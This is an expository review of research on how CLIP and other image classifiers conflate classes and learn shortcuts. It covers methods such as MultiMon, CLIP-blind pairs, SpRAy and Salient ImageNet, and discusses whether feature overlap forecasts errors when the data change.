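Distinguishing conflation from likeness requires a separate measure of how alike two things are. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) presents MultiMon, a program that uses another model for this measure. It looks for pairs of sentences that CLIP represents alike but that differ in meaning, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". CLIP classifies pictures by comparing them with captions, so any picture would score the same against two captions with the same representation.

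MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. It discards pairs whose cosine similarity is 0.7 or more in DistilRoBERTa, the reference text model. From the rest, it keeps the 150 pairs with the highest similarity in CLIP. A language model, GPT-4 in the main tests, then describes the patterns in these pairs and writes new pairs to fit each description. A new pair counts as a success if its similarity in CLIP is above 0.88.

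The program found 14 patterns, including failures to represent negation, numbers and spatial relations. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs succeeded, and for seven, at least three quarters did. Without the scraped pairs, the language models guessed only two of the 14 patterns.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether the collisions caused errors. They gave 100 of MultiMon's pairs to programs that generate pictures from text, and judged the results without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. In 80 per cent of the pairs, at least one picture did not match its sentence. The same was true of 20 per cent of pairs from a version of MultiMon that started with random sentences. They used these results to set the 0.88 threshold, at which 65 per cent of pairs produced an error.

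*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) traces part of the problem to CLIP's training, in which the model learns to match pictures with captions. If a bag of words is enough to find the right caption, this training does little to teach the model how the words fit together.

MultiMon will report a false collision if its reference, DistilRoBERTa, separates two sentences that mean the same thing, and it will miss a real collision if DistilRoBERTa overlooks the same difference as CLIP. The second error is a serious possibility, because 27 of the inputs that Tong and colleagues had found with CLIP caused errors about 70 per cent of the time in two picture generators that represent text differently. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the strict cut-off of 0.7 also excludes many pairs that do differ in meaning. MultiMon does not check the new pairs against the reference, so a pair of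 synonyms would count as a success until a person looked at the pictures.

### From sentences to pictures

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applied the idea to images, using DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, as the reference. The researchers looked for "CLIP-blind pairs", photographs that CLIP represents alike but DINOv2 does not. They then wrote questions about the visible differences, such as which way a dog is facing. People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Most of the multimodal models tested, several of which used CLIP to process images, did worse than random guessing when both answers in a pair had to be right.

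Later work kept the method but changed the thresholds. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) also used DINOv2, while *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) had people pick out the pairs that looked different.

| Work | Similarity in CLIP | Reference | Similarity in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Highest 150 pairs | DistilRoBERTa | Below 0.7 |
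| *Eyes Wide Shut?* | Above 0.95 | DINOv2 | Below 0.6 |
| *Visual Hallucinations* | At least 0.9 | DINOv2 | At most 0.55 |
| *Difficult Task Yes* | 0.96 to 0.99 | People | Clearly different |

None of these cut-offs marks a natural boundary, and a cosine of 0.9 need not mean the same thing in two models. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) avoids choosing one for each pair. It builds a table of the similarities between all the images in each model, subtracts one table from the other, and calculates the eigenvectors of the result. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue picks out a group of images that the first model clusters and the second does not. If two images have a similarity of 0.95 in the classifier and 0.40 in the reference, their part of the difference table is

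[ 0, 0.55 ; 0.55, 0 ]

The largest eigenvalue is 0.55, and its eigenvector gives both images equal weight. *KODA* (2026) searches for such groups by optimisation. Both methods find disagreements between two models, but a person still has to decide which model is right.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* also sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as direction and number, and found that two multimodal models built on CLIP tended to fail on the patterns where CLIP scored lowest. The correlations were above 0.7, but with only nine patterns, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting CLIP's scores on single patterns, because each pattern has only 15 pairs and one pair changes the score by 6.67 points.

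### Whether the difference is lost or unused

A collision in CLIP does not prove that the network has discarded the difference. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which passes the output of CLIP's image network, with the same weights, to a language model. The test used pairs of photographs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another. Each model had to match both photographs with the correct captions.

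CLIP succeeded on 1.9 per cent of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5 on 93.2 per cent. Random guessing would succeed on 25 per cent. CLIP scored far below chance because it chose the right caption for 49 per cent of individual photographs but almost never for both in a pair. Conflation would produce this pattern, since a model that gives both photographs the same caption always gets one right and one wrong.

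The information was in the part of the output that CLIP does not use for matching. CLIP compares captions with a single summary of the image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 reads a separate list of activations for each of 576 patches. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary alone, it succeeded on 8.7 per cent of the same pairs, compared with 68.9 per cent for a similarly trained version that had the patches. CLIP conflates left and right as a classifier even though its image network distinguishes them, so a report of conflation has to name the layer and the output it refers to. Where the conflation occurs also matters for repairing it, because further training of CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's data, with the image network fixed, did not help.

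A stricter standard is that two inputs must reach the model in identical form, but few cases meet it. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) prove that if the forms differ even slightly, some program could tell them apart, so meeting a similarity threshold does not prove that the difference is gone. They built pairs of images that have different right answers but become identical, bit for bit, when the software shrinks them to the size the model expects. As a simplified example, if the software averages neighbouring pixels, pixel values of 100 and 100 give the same result as 120 and 80. Every model must average exactly 50 per cent accuracy on such a pair.

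The construction worked for 17 of the 20 image-processing set-ups that Cakiroglu and colleagues examined. But the images are artificial, and they say that these images do not diagnose errors on natural ones. For natural images, an investigator can train a simple classifier on the activations, as with the hate speech tweets. If this classifier succeeds, the difference is present in the activations, but a failure may only mean that the classifier was not good enough.

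Similar representations can also produce very different outputs when a classifier depends on the small part that differs. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) compared clean photographs of birds with badly corrupted versions. The CLIP representations of the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.73, but the accuracy of three classifiers built on them fell from at least 75 per cent to between 16 and 29 per cent.

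### Allowing for expected overlap

With a threshold like MultiMon's, every pair above the line is equally suspect. A finer test would compare each pair's overlap with the amount expected from how alike the two classes are. The investigator would plot overlap against similarity in the reference for every class pair, fit a curve, and examine the pairs well above it.

Suppose that pairs as similar as malamutes and huskies have an average overlap of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If these two breeds have an overlap of 0.60, they are only one standard deviation above the average for their similarity. If pairs as dissimilar as sharks and baseballs average 0.10, with the same standard deviation, an overlap of 0.35 between sharks and baseballs is 2.5 standard deviations above average. Sharks and baseballs are therefore the better candidates for conflation, even though they overlap less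 than the two breeds do.

How similar two classes are expected to be depends on the reference model. A text model captures that a lemon and a tennis ball are different kinds of thing but not that both are round and yellow, so it would make their ordinary likeness look suspicious. A vision model would account for the colour and shape. Either model might make the overlap between a mortarboard and an academic gown seem expected, because the two appear together in both sentences and photographs. The test is weakest for such pairs because a network can most easily learn the objects that usually appear with a class instead of the class itself.

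Chance also produces outliers. If departures from the curve followed a normal distribution, about 3,100 of ImageNet's 499,500 class pairs would lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above it even if the classifier conflated no classes. The investigator would need to repeat the measurement on new images, or with a second network, and keep only the pairs that stand out again.

### Intervening on the features

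The remaining test is to make a change and measure its effect on the margin between the two classes. Ablating a shared feature that both classes weight equally doesn't show how well the classifier separates them by other means, because the feature cancels out of the margin. Wong and colleagues ablated features that the classes used unequally.

Changing the property that ought to separate the classes is more informative. In the invented classifier, a picture of someone in a cap and gown, with the face visible, scores 3 for "mortarboard" and 7 for "academic gown". Editing out the gown changes the scores to 3 and 4. The margin falls from 4 to 1, so the classifier responds to the gown, but it wrongly labels the edited picture "academic gown" because the face and cap count for too much. If the margin had not moved, the classifier would be treating pictures with and without a gown alike. The left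 and right photographs apply this test to CLIP, since they change the position of the objects and little else.

Leavitt and Morcos point out that redundant units also complicate interventions inside the network, because removing one of them can make essential information look unimportant. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports a similar problem with ablating sparse autoencoder features to find out why a model failed on CLIP-blind pairs. In one case, removing the features related to sitting took two rounds of ablation. An investigator who stopped after the first could have wrongly concluded that sitting played no part in the error.

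Edited pictures avoid this problem because each edit changes the evidence for every unit at once. But they test only the differences that somebody thought to edit. A developer who removed only the gowns from photographs would not learn that the faces were causing the errors.

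## Whether overlap reveals shortcuts

A search for shared features would also miss the faces, because they count only towards "academic gown". This is a problem for one of the main reasons to measure overlap, the idea that an unexpected overlap between two classes exposes a shortcut.

A feature that supports both "hippopotamus" and "drake" (a male duck) can hardly represent the shape of either animal. It more likely represents the water around them. The less alike two classes are, the fewer legitimate features they can share, so a feature that supports both probably comes from the surroundings or mixes unrelated patterns, as with the baseball and the shark. This is a good reason to be suspicious of an unexpected overlap, but it gives no reason to think that most shortcuts produce one.

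### Shared and single-class shortcuts

A shared shortcut wrongly supports several classes, as water does for the hippopotamus and the drake. A single-class shortcut supports only one. Wong and colleagues' chain-link fence, which pushed a network towards "ballplayer", could be of this kind. Suppose a classifier has these weights:

| Feature | Ballplayer | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 3 | 0 |
| Bat and uniform | 4 | 0 |
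| Fur and whiskers | 0 | 2.5 |

The two classes share no features, and the cosine between their weights is zero. Yet a cat behind a fence scores 2.5 for "cat" and 3 for "ballplayer", so the classifier labels it a ballplayer.

The distance between classes' average activations doesn't reveal shortcuts any better. If 60 per cent of the ballplayer photographs include a fence and none of the cat photographs do, the average activations are (0.6, 1, 0) for ballplayers and (0, 0, 1) for cats. The distance between them is 1.54, compared with 1.41 without the fence, so the shortcut makes this pair look safer.

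A shortcut that two classes share does show up as overlap, but the errors it causes may involve a third class. Suppose water adds 3 points to the scores for both "drake" and "hippopotamus", and an image of a cow standing in a river scores 2.5 for "cow". Both other classes then outscore "cow". An overlap measure would flag drakes and hippopotamuses, but water doesn't change the difference between those two scores, so a developer who tested only that pair might find no errors.

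Training also encourages a network to learn shortcuts found in a single class more than shared ones. A fence identifies the label if fences appear only in photographs of ballplayers, but it leaves ten equally likely labels if they appear equally often in ten equally common classes. The shortcuts most useful to a classifier are therefore often ones that overlap does not reveal, because only one class has them.

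Overlap is best at revealing a shortcut for one class when the shortcut is real evidence for another, as the cap is in the invented classifier. Whether the classifier has that other class depends on which classes the developer happened to include. If the fence classifier also had a class called "fence", the overlap between "fence" and "ballplayer" would reveal the shortcut.

### Clustering the explanations within a class

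The alternative is to study one class at a time and ask how the classifier recognises it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) does this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

SpRAy first makes a heatmap for every image in a class, showing how much each part of the image contributed to the score. It then measures how similar the heatmaps are. As Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain, one common choice is:

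similarity(i, j) = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

Here h_i and h_j are two heatmaps, and σ sets how quickly their similarity falls with distance. If σ is 1, heatmaps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and those at a distance of 3 have 0.01. The program builds a matrix from the similarities and calculates its eigenvalues. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the heatmaps form separate clusters, which may correspond to different ways of recognising the class.

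Lapuschkin's team applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. They found that an older type of classifier, which does not use a neural network, had four strategies for recognizing horses, each corresponding to a cluster of heatmaps. One cluster focused on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two focused on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse".

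SpRAy also found a fault that the team had missed when they inspected a neural network's heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye. The network needed square images, so the software padded the edges of any that weren't square. The padding on aeroplane images was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for that class. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

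Researchers still use SpRAy. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, a 2025 study of brain scans, used it to group a classifier's heatmaps. Delzer and Bender illustrate it with handwritten digits in which half the zeros were red and the rest of the digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the network classified by colour from those it classified by shape. But in their experiments, which had little data and very few examples that broke the correlation, SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

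Their most consistently effective repair used counterfactual images, which are photographs altered just enough to change the classifier's label. If making a watermark bolder changes the label from "not smiling" to "smiling" while the mouth stays the same, the watermark is a shortcut. The method needs no overlap between classes, but it is hard to scale up because, with 1,000 classes, each image has 999 other labels to try.

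### Asking people which features are part of the object

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had crowd workers judge whether the features a network uses for a class represent part of the object, a separate object or the background. They took 232 ImageNet classes, mostly ones that networks classified very well or very badly, and ranked the penultimate-layer features of a robust network by their average contribution to the class score. Five workers judged each of the top five features for a class by looking at the images that activated it most strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted.

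They judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, meaning not part of the object. These came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. To check that the judgements applied to more than a few images, the researchers gathered 65 images for each spurious feature. Workers compared the images with the strongest responses to those with the weakest, and for 152 of the 160 features, most workers said that both groups highlighted the same thing.

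Singla and Feizi then added random noise to the highlighted areas and measured how much the accuracy of an ordinary network fell. For the drake, noise on either of the two spurious areas, one of which was the water, lowered accuracy from 95.4 per cent by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object.

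These comparisons can exaggerate the importance of the background, because a background usually covers more of the image and so receives more noise. The researchers repeated the test for some classes with similar amounts of noise in both regions. For the drake, the water still mattered more than the bird. The result reversed for three other birds, the house finch, the coucal and the jacamar. For the house finch, noise on the bird caused a fall of 60 points, while noise on the spurious feature caused a fall of 25.

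Singla and Feizi's study also contains some of the best evidence that overlap reveals shortcuts. They counted the spurious features that classes shared, and found that tree branches were a spurious feature for both the junco, a small bird, and the titi, a monkey. One feature that responded to water was spurious for the black swan, merganser, coot, drake and hippopotamus. An overlap measure would probably have drawn attention to the hippopotamus.

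Many of the other spurious features would have been harder to catch. The paper's main gallery, which is not a random sample, illustrates 59 spurious features, and the feature numbers show that at least 23 of them are shared with another class in the study. Some of those links are unsurprising, such as dock with lakeside and wok with soup bowl, so a developer looking only for unexpected overlap might dismiss them. The paper's illustrations show no such link for the other 36, though some may overlap with classes outside the study, which covered less than a quarter of ImageNet's classes.

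### Images that contain only the shortcut

Noise can show that a classifier uses the background, but not that the background alone is enough to produce the label. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used real photographs to test whether it was enough. They call a spurious feature harmful if the classifier predicts the class when the feature is present and the object is not.

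To find candidates, they multiplied each penultimate feature by its weight for the class, and looked for the combinations that varied most among the class's training images. This technique, principal component analysis, lets them rewrite the score as a sum:

score(c) = constant + Σ_l α_l

Each α_l is the contribution of one combination. A bird feeder was clearly visible in about 15 per cent of the hummingbird photographs, so its contribution varied a good deal between images. Ranking features by their average contribution, as Singla and Feizi did, can miss such a feature. If the feeder adds 3 points when present, it averages only 0.45 points over the class, less than a beak that always adds 1. Ranking features by how much their contributions vary could instead miss a background that appears in every photograph of a class, because its contribution would hardly vary.

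The researchers generated an image for each combination and kept the ten per class to which the classifier assigned the highest probability of that class. They then showed these images to a person alongside the matching training photographs. Checking all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 harmful features remained across 233 classes.

For each of 100 features, Neuhaus and colleagues then collected 75 photographs that contained the feature but not the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. The error rates on this collection are inflated because the team accepted only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had already mislabelled. In a smaller but more informative check without this filter, the robust network labelled 6 of 10 bird feeders "hummingbird", 8 of 10 canal scenes without gondolas "gondola" and 7 of 10 American flags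 without flagpoles "flagpole".

The team's repair removes a harmful combination's contribution whenever it is positive. It cut the three counts to 3, 4 and 0 and lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs only from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. A stronger network with 87 per cent accuracy still labelled every photograph in the "puck" set as a puck, although the set showed only things such as ice hockey players and the edge of the rink.

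Training with more classes helped. One network trained on the larger set of ImageNet labels, which includes classes for flags and bird feeders, ranked a real example of a class above a photograph of the shortcut 93 per cent of the time. The same design trained on 1,000 classes did so 85 per cent of the time. When the shortcut has its own class, the network can assign the photograph to that class instead.

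### Which finds an overlap measure would have caught

Neuhaus's team distinguish two kinds of harmful feature. In a "spurious class extension", the classifier assigns a class to anything that contains the feature, as with the bird feeder. A "spurious shared feature" appears in photographs of two classes but more often in one, so the classifier associates it with that one. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, and the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat".

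Two classes can share a feature in their photographs without sharing it in the classifier's weights. For example, a fountain with a jet of water activates the same jet feature as a fireboat, so a measure based on activations should detect the overlap. But if the decision layer gives that feature a large weight for "fireboat" and zero weight for "fountain", a comparison of weights will miss it.

None of these three studies tested a general overlap measure on its finds, but their descriptions suggest what one would have detected.

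| Shortcut | Label it supports | Likely to appear as overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| Source tag | Horse | No, because the tag was distinctive of horse photographs |
| Blue padding | Aeroplane | Only if another class often has plain blue edges |
| Water | Drake, hippopotamus and others | Yes |
| Tree branches | Junco, titi | Yes |
| Bird feeder | Hummingbird | Not the feeder, but its flower-like parts might link hummingbirds with bees |
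| Graffiti | Freight car | Probably not |
| White fence | English foxhound | Probably not |
| Jet of water | Fireboat | In the activations, but perhaps not in the weights |

It would be easy to test directly whether overlap reveals shortcuts, using networks trained with a known shortcut. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a coloured square in the corner of some training photographs of dogs, but none of ships or cars. They varied the share of dog photographs with the square from 0 to 100 per cent and trained a network on each version. They then added the square to test photographs of ships. Their method, which traces a prediction back to parts of the training images, pointed to the square more often when more of the dog photographs had contained it. Calculating overlap for the same series of networks would show whether it rises, falls or stays flat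 as they come to depend on the square.

### People who do not know what to look for

Most of these methods still need a person to recognise the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well people do this when nobody has told them what the shortcut might be. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted each shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in only one class of the training images.

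They measured how much each network depended on a shortcut by adding the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the fraction of those images that the network then gives the shortcut's label. In the fence example, it would be the fraction of other pictures that the network labels as ballplayers once a fence is added. They classed networks with a score above 0.85 as faulty and those with scores below 0.1 for every shortcut as sound.

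In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. One group saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and another saw TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses. A third group saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings, split by whether the researchers had told people about possible shortcuts.

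| Explanation | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who did not know about the shortcuts did not clearly reject the faulty classifier, whichever explanation they saw. The explanations helped somewhat, since the median fell from 4 to 3, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. People rejected it only when they knew about the shortcuts and had TCAV scores.

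Heatmaps also raised false alarms. For the hand X-rays, the researchers scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Networks that used the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the type of heatmap, but sound networks scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A bright patch over the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

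The study did not test lists of shared features or generated prototypes, so it does not show that these would fail in the same way. But both also rely on a person noticing that something is wrong, and a list of shared features would omit a single-class shortcut.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way of scoring different kinds of explanation on the same scale, using networks with and without a planted shortcut. This is a fair test of whether the explanations contain the information needed to detect a shortcut, but a developer with one suspect classifier and no sound copy to compare it with has a harder task. The instructions for a user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warned participants about shortcuts, gave the example of snow behind wolves, and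 asked them to mark irrelevant concepts. Like Adebayo's informed group, these participants had been told about shortcuts beforehand, so their success would not settle the dispute over whether explanations reveal unknown ones.

Newer methods automate more of the work. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the parts of a recording that explain a classifier's decisions and have several audio-language models describe them. A language model then lists the concepts that recur for each class, and a person checks the list. In tests with and without misleading correlations in the data, the method reliably found shortcuts, such as treating laughter as evidence of "applause". The person checking the list can notice "laughter" beside "applause" without having suspected the shortcut beforehand, which removes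 part of the difficulty that Adebayo's team found.

*UNMASK* (2026) presents a way to find shortcuts in text classifiers and verify that they have a causal effect. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports a 79 per cent success rate at detecting planted shortcuts in datasets where the shortcut belonged to a single class.

### Backgrounds that do not predict the label

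The shortcuts discussed so far all predict a label in the training data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Feature Contamination* that networks can also learn background features uncorrelated with the label, and that this can cause errors when the background changes.

The cause is the way a ReLU neuron learns. The neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, and an image that leaves it at zero does not change its weights. During training, many neurons come to respond mainly to one class. Suppose a neuron is active for 95 per cent of malamutes and 5 per cent of huskies, and that a background feature, such as brightness, averages 0.5 for both breeds. Malamutes push the neuron's weight on brightness up and huskies push it down. The net push is roughly:

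0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45

The weight therefore grows, although brightness is unrelated to the breed. In a linear network every image affects every neuron, so the pushes cancel (0.5 − 0.5 = 0) and the weight stays near zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that the two types of network differ in this way in their mathematical model.

The extra weight does no harm while the background stays the same. Suppose the malamute's own features give the neuron an input of 1, and brightness has a weight of 1.2. At the usual brightness of 0.5, the total is 1.6. If new photographs are much darker and brightness falls to −0.9, the total is −0.08, so the neuron outputs zero even though the dog's own features still contribute 1. In the mathematical model, the error becomes very small on data like the training set but remains substantial when the background shifts.

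The evidence from deeper networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP and similar models, which are robust to changes in the data. On the ImageNet-based tests, the copies performed about as well as the originals on familiar data but closed only about half the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. The researchers argue that misleading correlations cannot explain this, since the copies learned from the same good representations. But a copy matches the original only on the training images, so it could have learned to reproduce the original's features through shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues also added red pixels to CIFAR-10 images at random, regardless of label, and the colours of a network's learned features visibly changed.

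The proofs apply to networks with two layers and two classes, so they do not show how many real errors have this cause. Where it occurs, most of the methods above would probably miss it. A background that is equally common in every class isn't evidence for any one label, so adding it to other images may not produce a consistent error, and a list of concepts that recur for one class need not include it. It also would not create an unexpected overlap, because it would affect many pairs of classes to a similar degree. To find it, a developer has to change the background while keeping the object the same. Zhang's team did this by altering the style of photographs, and the heatmaps of a copied network then showed less weight on the main object.

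## Whether overlap forecasts errors when the data change

Zhang's team could choose which backgrounds to change, but a developer about to release a classifier usually doesn't know how the new data will differ from the training set. If the classes that overlap inside a network are the ones it will confuse in a new setting, the developer can collect photographs of those classes in advance. Tian and colleagues checked DeepInspect against errors on ordinary test images, so their results don't show whether overlap predicts errors on changed data. Many studies examine changed data, but most forecast something other than which classes a network will confuse.

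### What there is to forecast

Overlap might forecast which pairs of classes the classifier will confuse, how far overall accuracy will drop, or which of several models will perform best. A correct forecast of overall accuracy doesn't show where the errors will occur. If accuracy in a ten-class problem falls from 90 to 81 per cent, the classifier may have lost nine points in every class, or it may now get one class entirely wrong and the rest as before. Someone choosing between two models only needs to know which will perform better.

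The kind of change matters too. Corruption adds noise, blur or fog to pictures of the same kind. In a change of context, the same classes appear in new places or styles. When the classes themselves are new, the developer keeps the network's features but trains a new decision layer on them.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes four test sets built around ImageNet to study changes of context. ImageNet-V2, which has the mildest change, is a new collection of photographs for the same task. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R has pictures that are not realistic photographs. ImageNet-A has unaltered photographs, from 200 classes, that are difficult for ordinary ImageNet networks to classify. A fifth set, ObjectNet, shows household objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

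Doing well under one kind of change is a poor predictor of doing well under another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to corruption does not in general carry over to ImageNet-R. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared copies of the same network from repeated training runs. The copies that did better on sketches were no more likely to do better on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001, where 1 would mean that one accuracy fully determines the other). Even between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which both contain many sketch-like images, R² was only 0.14. A forecast of errors therefore has to specify which change in the data it covers.

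### Two classes and a shift

The model with two normal distributions, in which the averages for malamutes and huskies lie Δ standard deviations apart with the boundary halfway between them, shows when overlap should work as a forecast. Suppose that new photographs move the malamutes a distance δ towards the boundary, while the huskies and the boundary stay where they were. The error rate for malamutes becomes:

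error = Φ(−(Δ/2 − δ))

The next table compares a close pair of classes with a distant pair. The last row shows a different kind of change, in which the averages stay the same but the spread of both classes doubles, as it might with noisier data.

| Change | Error at Δ = 4 | Error at Δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| One class moves by 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| One class moves by 3.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% |
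| Spread doubles | 15.9% | 2.3% |

In every row the close pair has more errors than the distant one, so a ranking made before the change would still be right, but only because each row applies the same change to both pairs. If the distant pair moves by 3.5 and the close pair doesn't move, the distant pair's error rate is 31 per cent and the close pair's is 2.3 per cent, so the ranking is wrong.

Real changes probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each pair moves by its own random amount, averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A distant pair will then have a higher error rate than a close pair about 8 per cent of the time, or 24 per cent if the standard deviation is 2. Even 8 per cent matters, because most pairs of classes are distant. With 1,000 distant pairs and a standard deviation of 1, about 23 would overtake a close pair that had not moved, and a developer who checked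 only the close pairs would miss them.

A measure of overlap that has one value per pair of classes also cannot show which class's errors will rise, because that depends on the direction of the movement. If Δ is 4 and both classes move by 1 in the same direction, the errors on one class rise from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent while those on the other fall to 0.1 per cent.

It is easy to construct a change in the data that mainly affects one pair of classes. *Interpretable Distribution Shift Detection using Optimal Transport* (2022) added noise to handwritten 1s, left the other digits alone, and then matched the new images to the old ones as closely as possible. The noisy 1s matched clean 8s better than clean 1s, and few people would have expected trouble with that pair. Photographs of mortarboards with faces are a more natural case, since a face makes the mortarboard more similar to the academic gown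 but doesn't bring most other pairs closer together.

### Whether the same pairs stay confused

If a network kept confusing the same pairs of classes after the data changed, its errors on the original test set would already be a useful forecast, and overlap would have to improve on it. The clearest evidence that confusions persist comes from *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which compares confusion matrices for CIFAR-10 across 15 kinds of image corruption. Accuracy varied, but the pattern of confusions tended to stay the same. The researchers therefore conjecture that a correction learned only from the training data will keep working on corrupted test images.

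However, the averages in these networks' normalisation layers had been recalculated from the corrupted images, which can undo part of the effect a corruption has on all classes alike. The pattern may be less stable in a network without this adaptation. CIFAR-10 also has only 45 pairs of classes, and the pattern's stability was judged by eye from the matrices rather than measured as a correlation.

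Results for handwritten digits are more mixed. In *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024) applied 12 kinds of alteration to the MNIST test images, at ten strengths each. Average accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent at the mildest level to 48.8 per cent at the strongest. On the original images, the most common error was labelling a 9 as a 7. This pair did not stand out in their matrix for the altered images, although the tendency to label a 7 as a 2 persisted.

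The way they built the matrix makes the disappearance of the 9s hard to interpret. They averaged the network's output probabilities for each digit to find a centre, and measured the distance D from the centre for digit c to the nearest image of digit y. The entry in the matrix is:

L(y, c) = (1/D_y,c) / Σ_k (1/D_y,k)

If the nearest 7 is 0.1 from the centre for 2 and 0.4 from the centre for 1, the matrix gives the first confusion four times the likelihood of the second. But each distance depends on one image out of about 120,000. A single 9 that looks exactly like a 7 has the same effect as 10,000 such 9s, so the matrix can't show which error is common. A count of errors on the same images would have been more informative. The matrix also requires the altered images and their labels, so it can't forecast confusions before the data change.

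A change of context can affect some classes much more than others. *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks* (2019) tested classifiers that identify parts of a cell from microscope images. One type of classifier recognised 98.9 per cent of early endosomes in one test set but only 68.4 per cent in another, while it recognised more than 97 per cent of every other class in both. Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this drop. Across the classifiers, the two most common errors were confusions between parts that look alike, such as early endosomes and the Golgi apparatus. The classifiers generally still recognised classes that looked unlike any other, such as the cytosol, after every change.

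This is the most encouraging pattern for using overlap to forecast errors. A measure of similarity could not have predicted that the endosomes would be most affected, but it could have narrowed down the labels they would receive. However, the dataset has only seven classes, and the researchers judged similarity from how the images looked, not from the network's features.

Some errors occur between classes that are not alike. In *Semantic Bridging Domains* (2026), researchers adapted a classifier from computer-generated pictures to real photographs of 12 kinds of object. The adapted classifier still confused buses with trucks and bicycles with motorcycles, as one would expect. It also labelled cars as people 916 times, an error that a list of similar classes would leave out. That number depends on how many cars the collection contains, and some of the photographs may show a person near the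 car.

### Image-text models and the names of classes

The evidence about pairs is less direct for ImageNet and its variants. Shao and colleagues trained CAPT to avoid confusions that an earlier model had made on ImageNet, then tested it on four of the variants without further training. CAPT and a rival method, TAC, were about equally accurate on ImageNet itself (72.7 and 72.8 per cent), but CAPT led by 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, 6.0 on ImageNet-A, 5.1 on ImageNet-R and 0.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. If learning to avoid the old confusions helps on new images, the same confusions presumably occur there.

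But CAPT builds on PromptKD, which is missing from that comparison and may account for much of the lead. A second test compared all three methods on ten other collections of photographs. TAC averaged 66.5 per cent, PromptKD 71.3 and CAPT 72.0. PromptKD therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of CAPT's advantage over TAC without any training on confused pairs.

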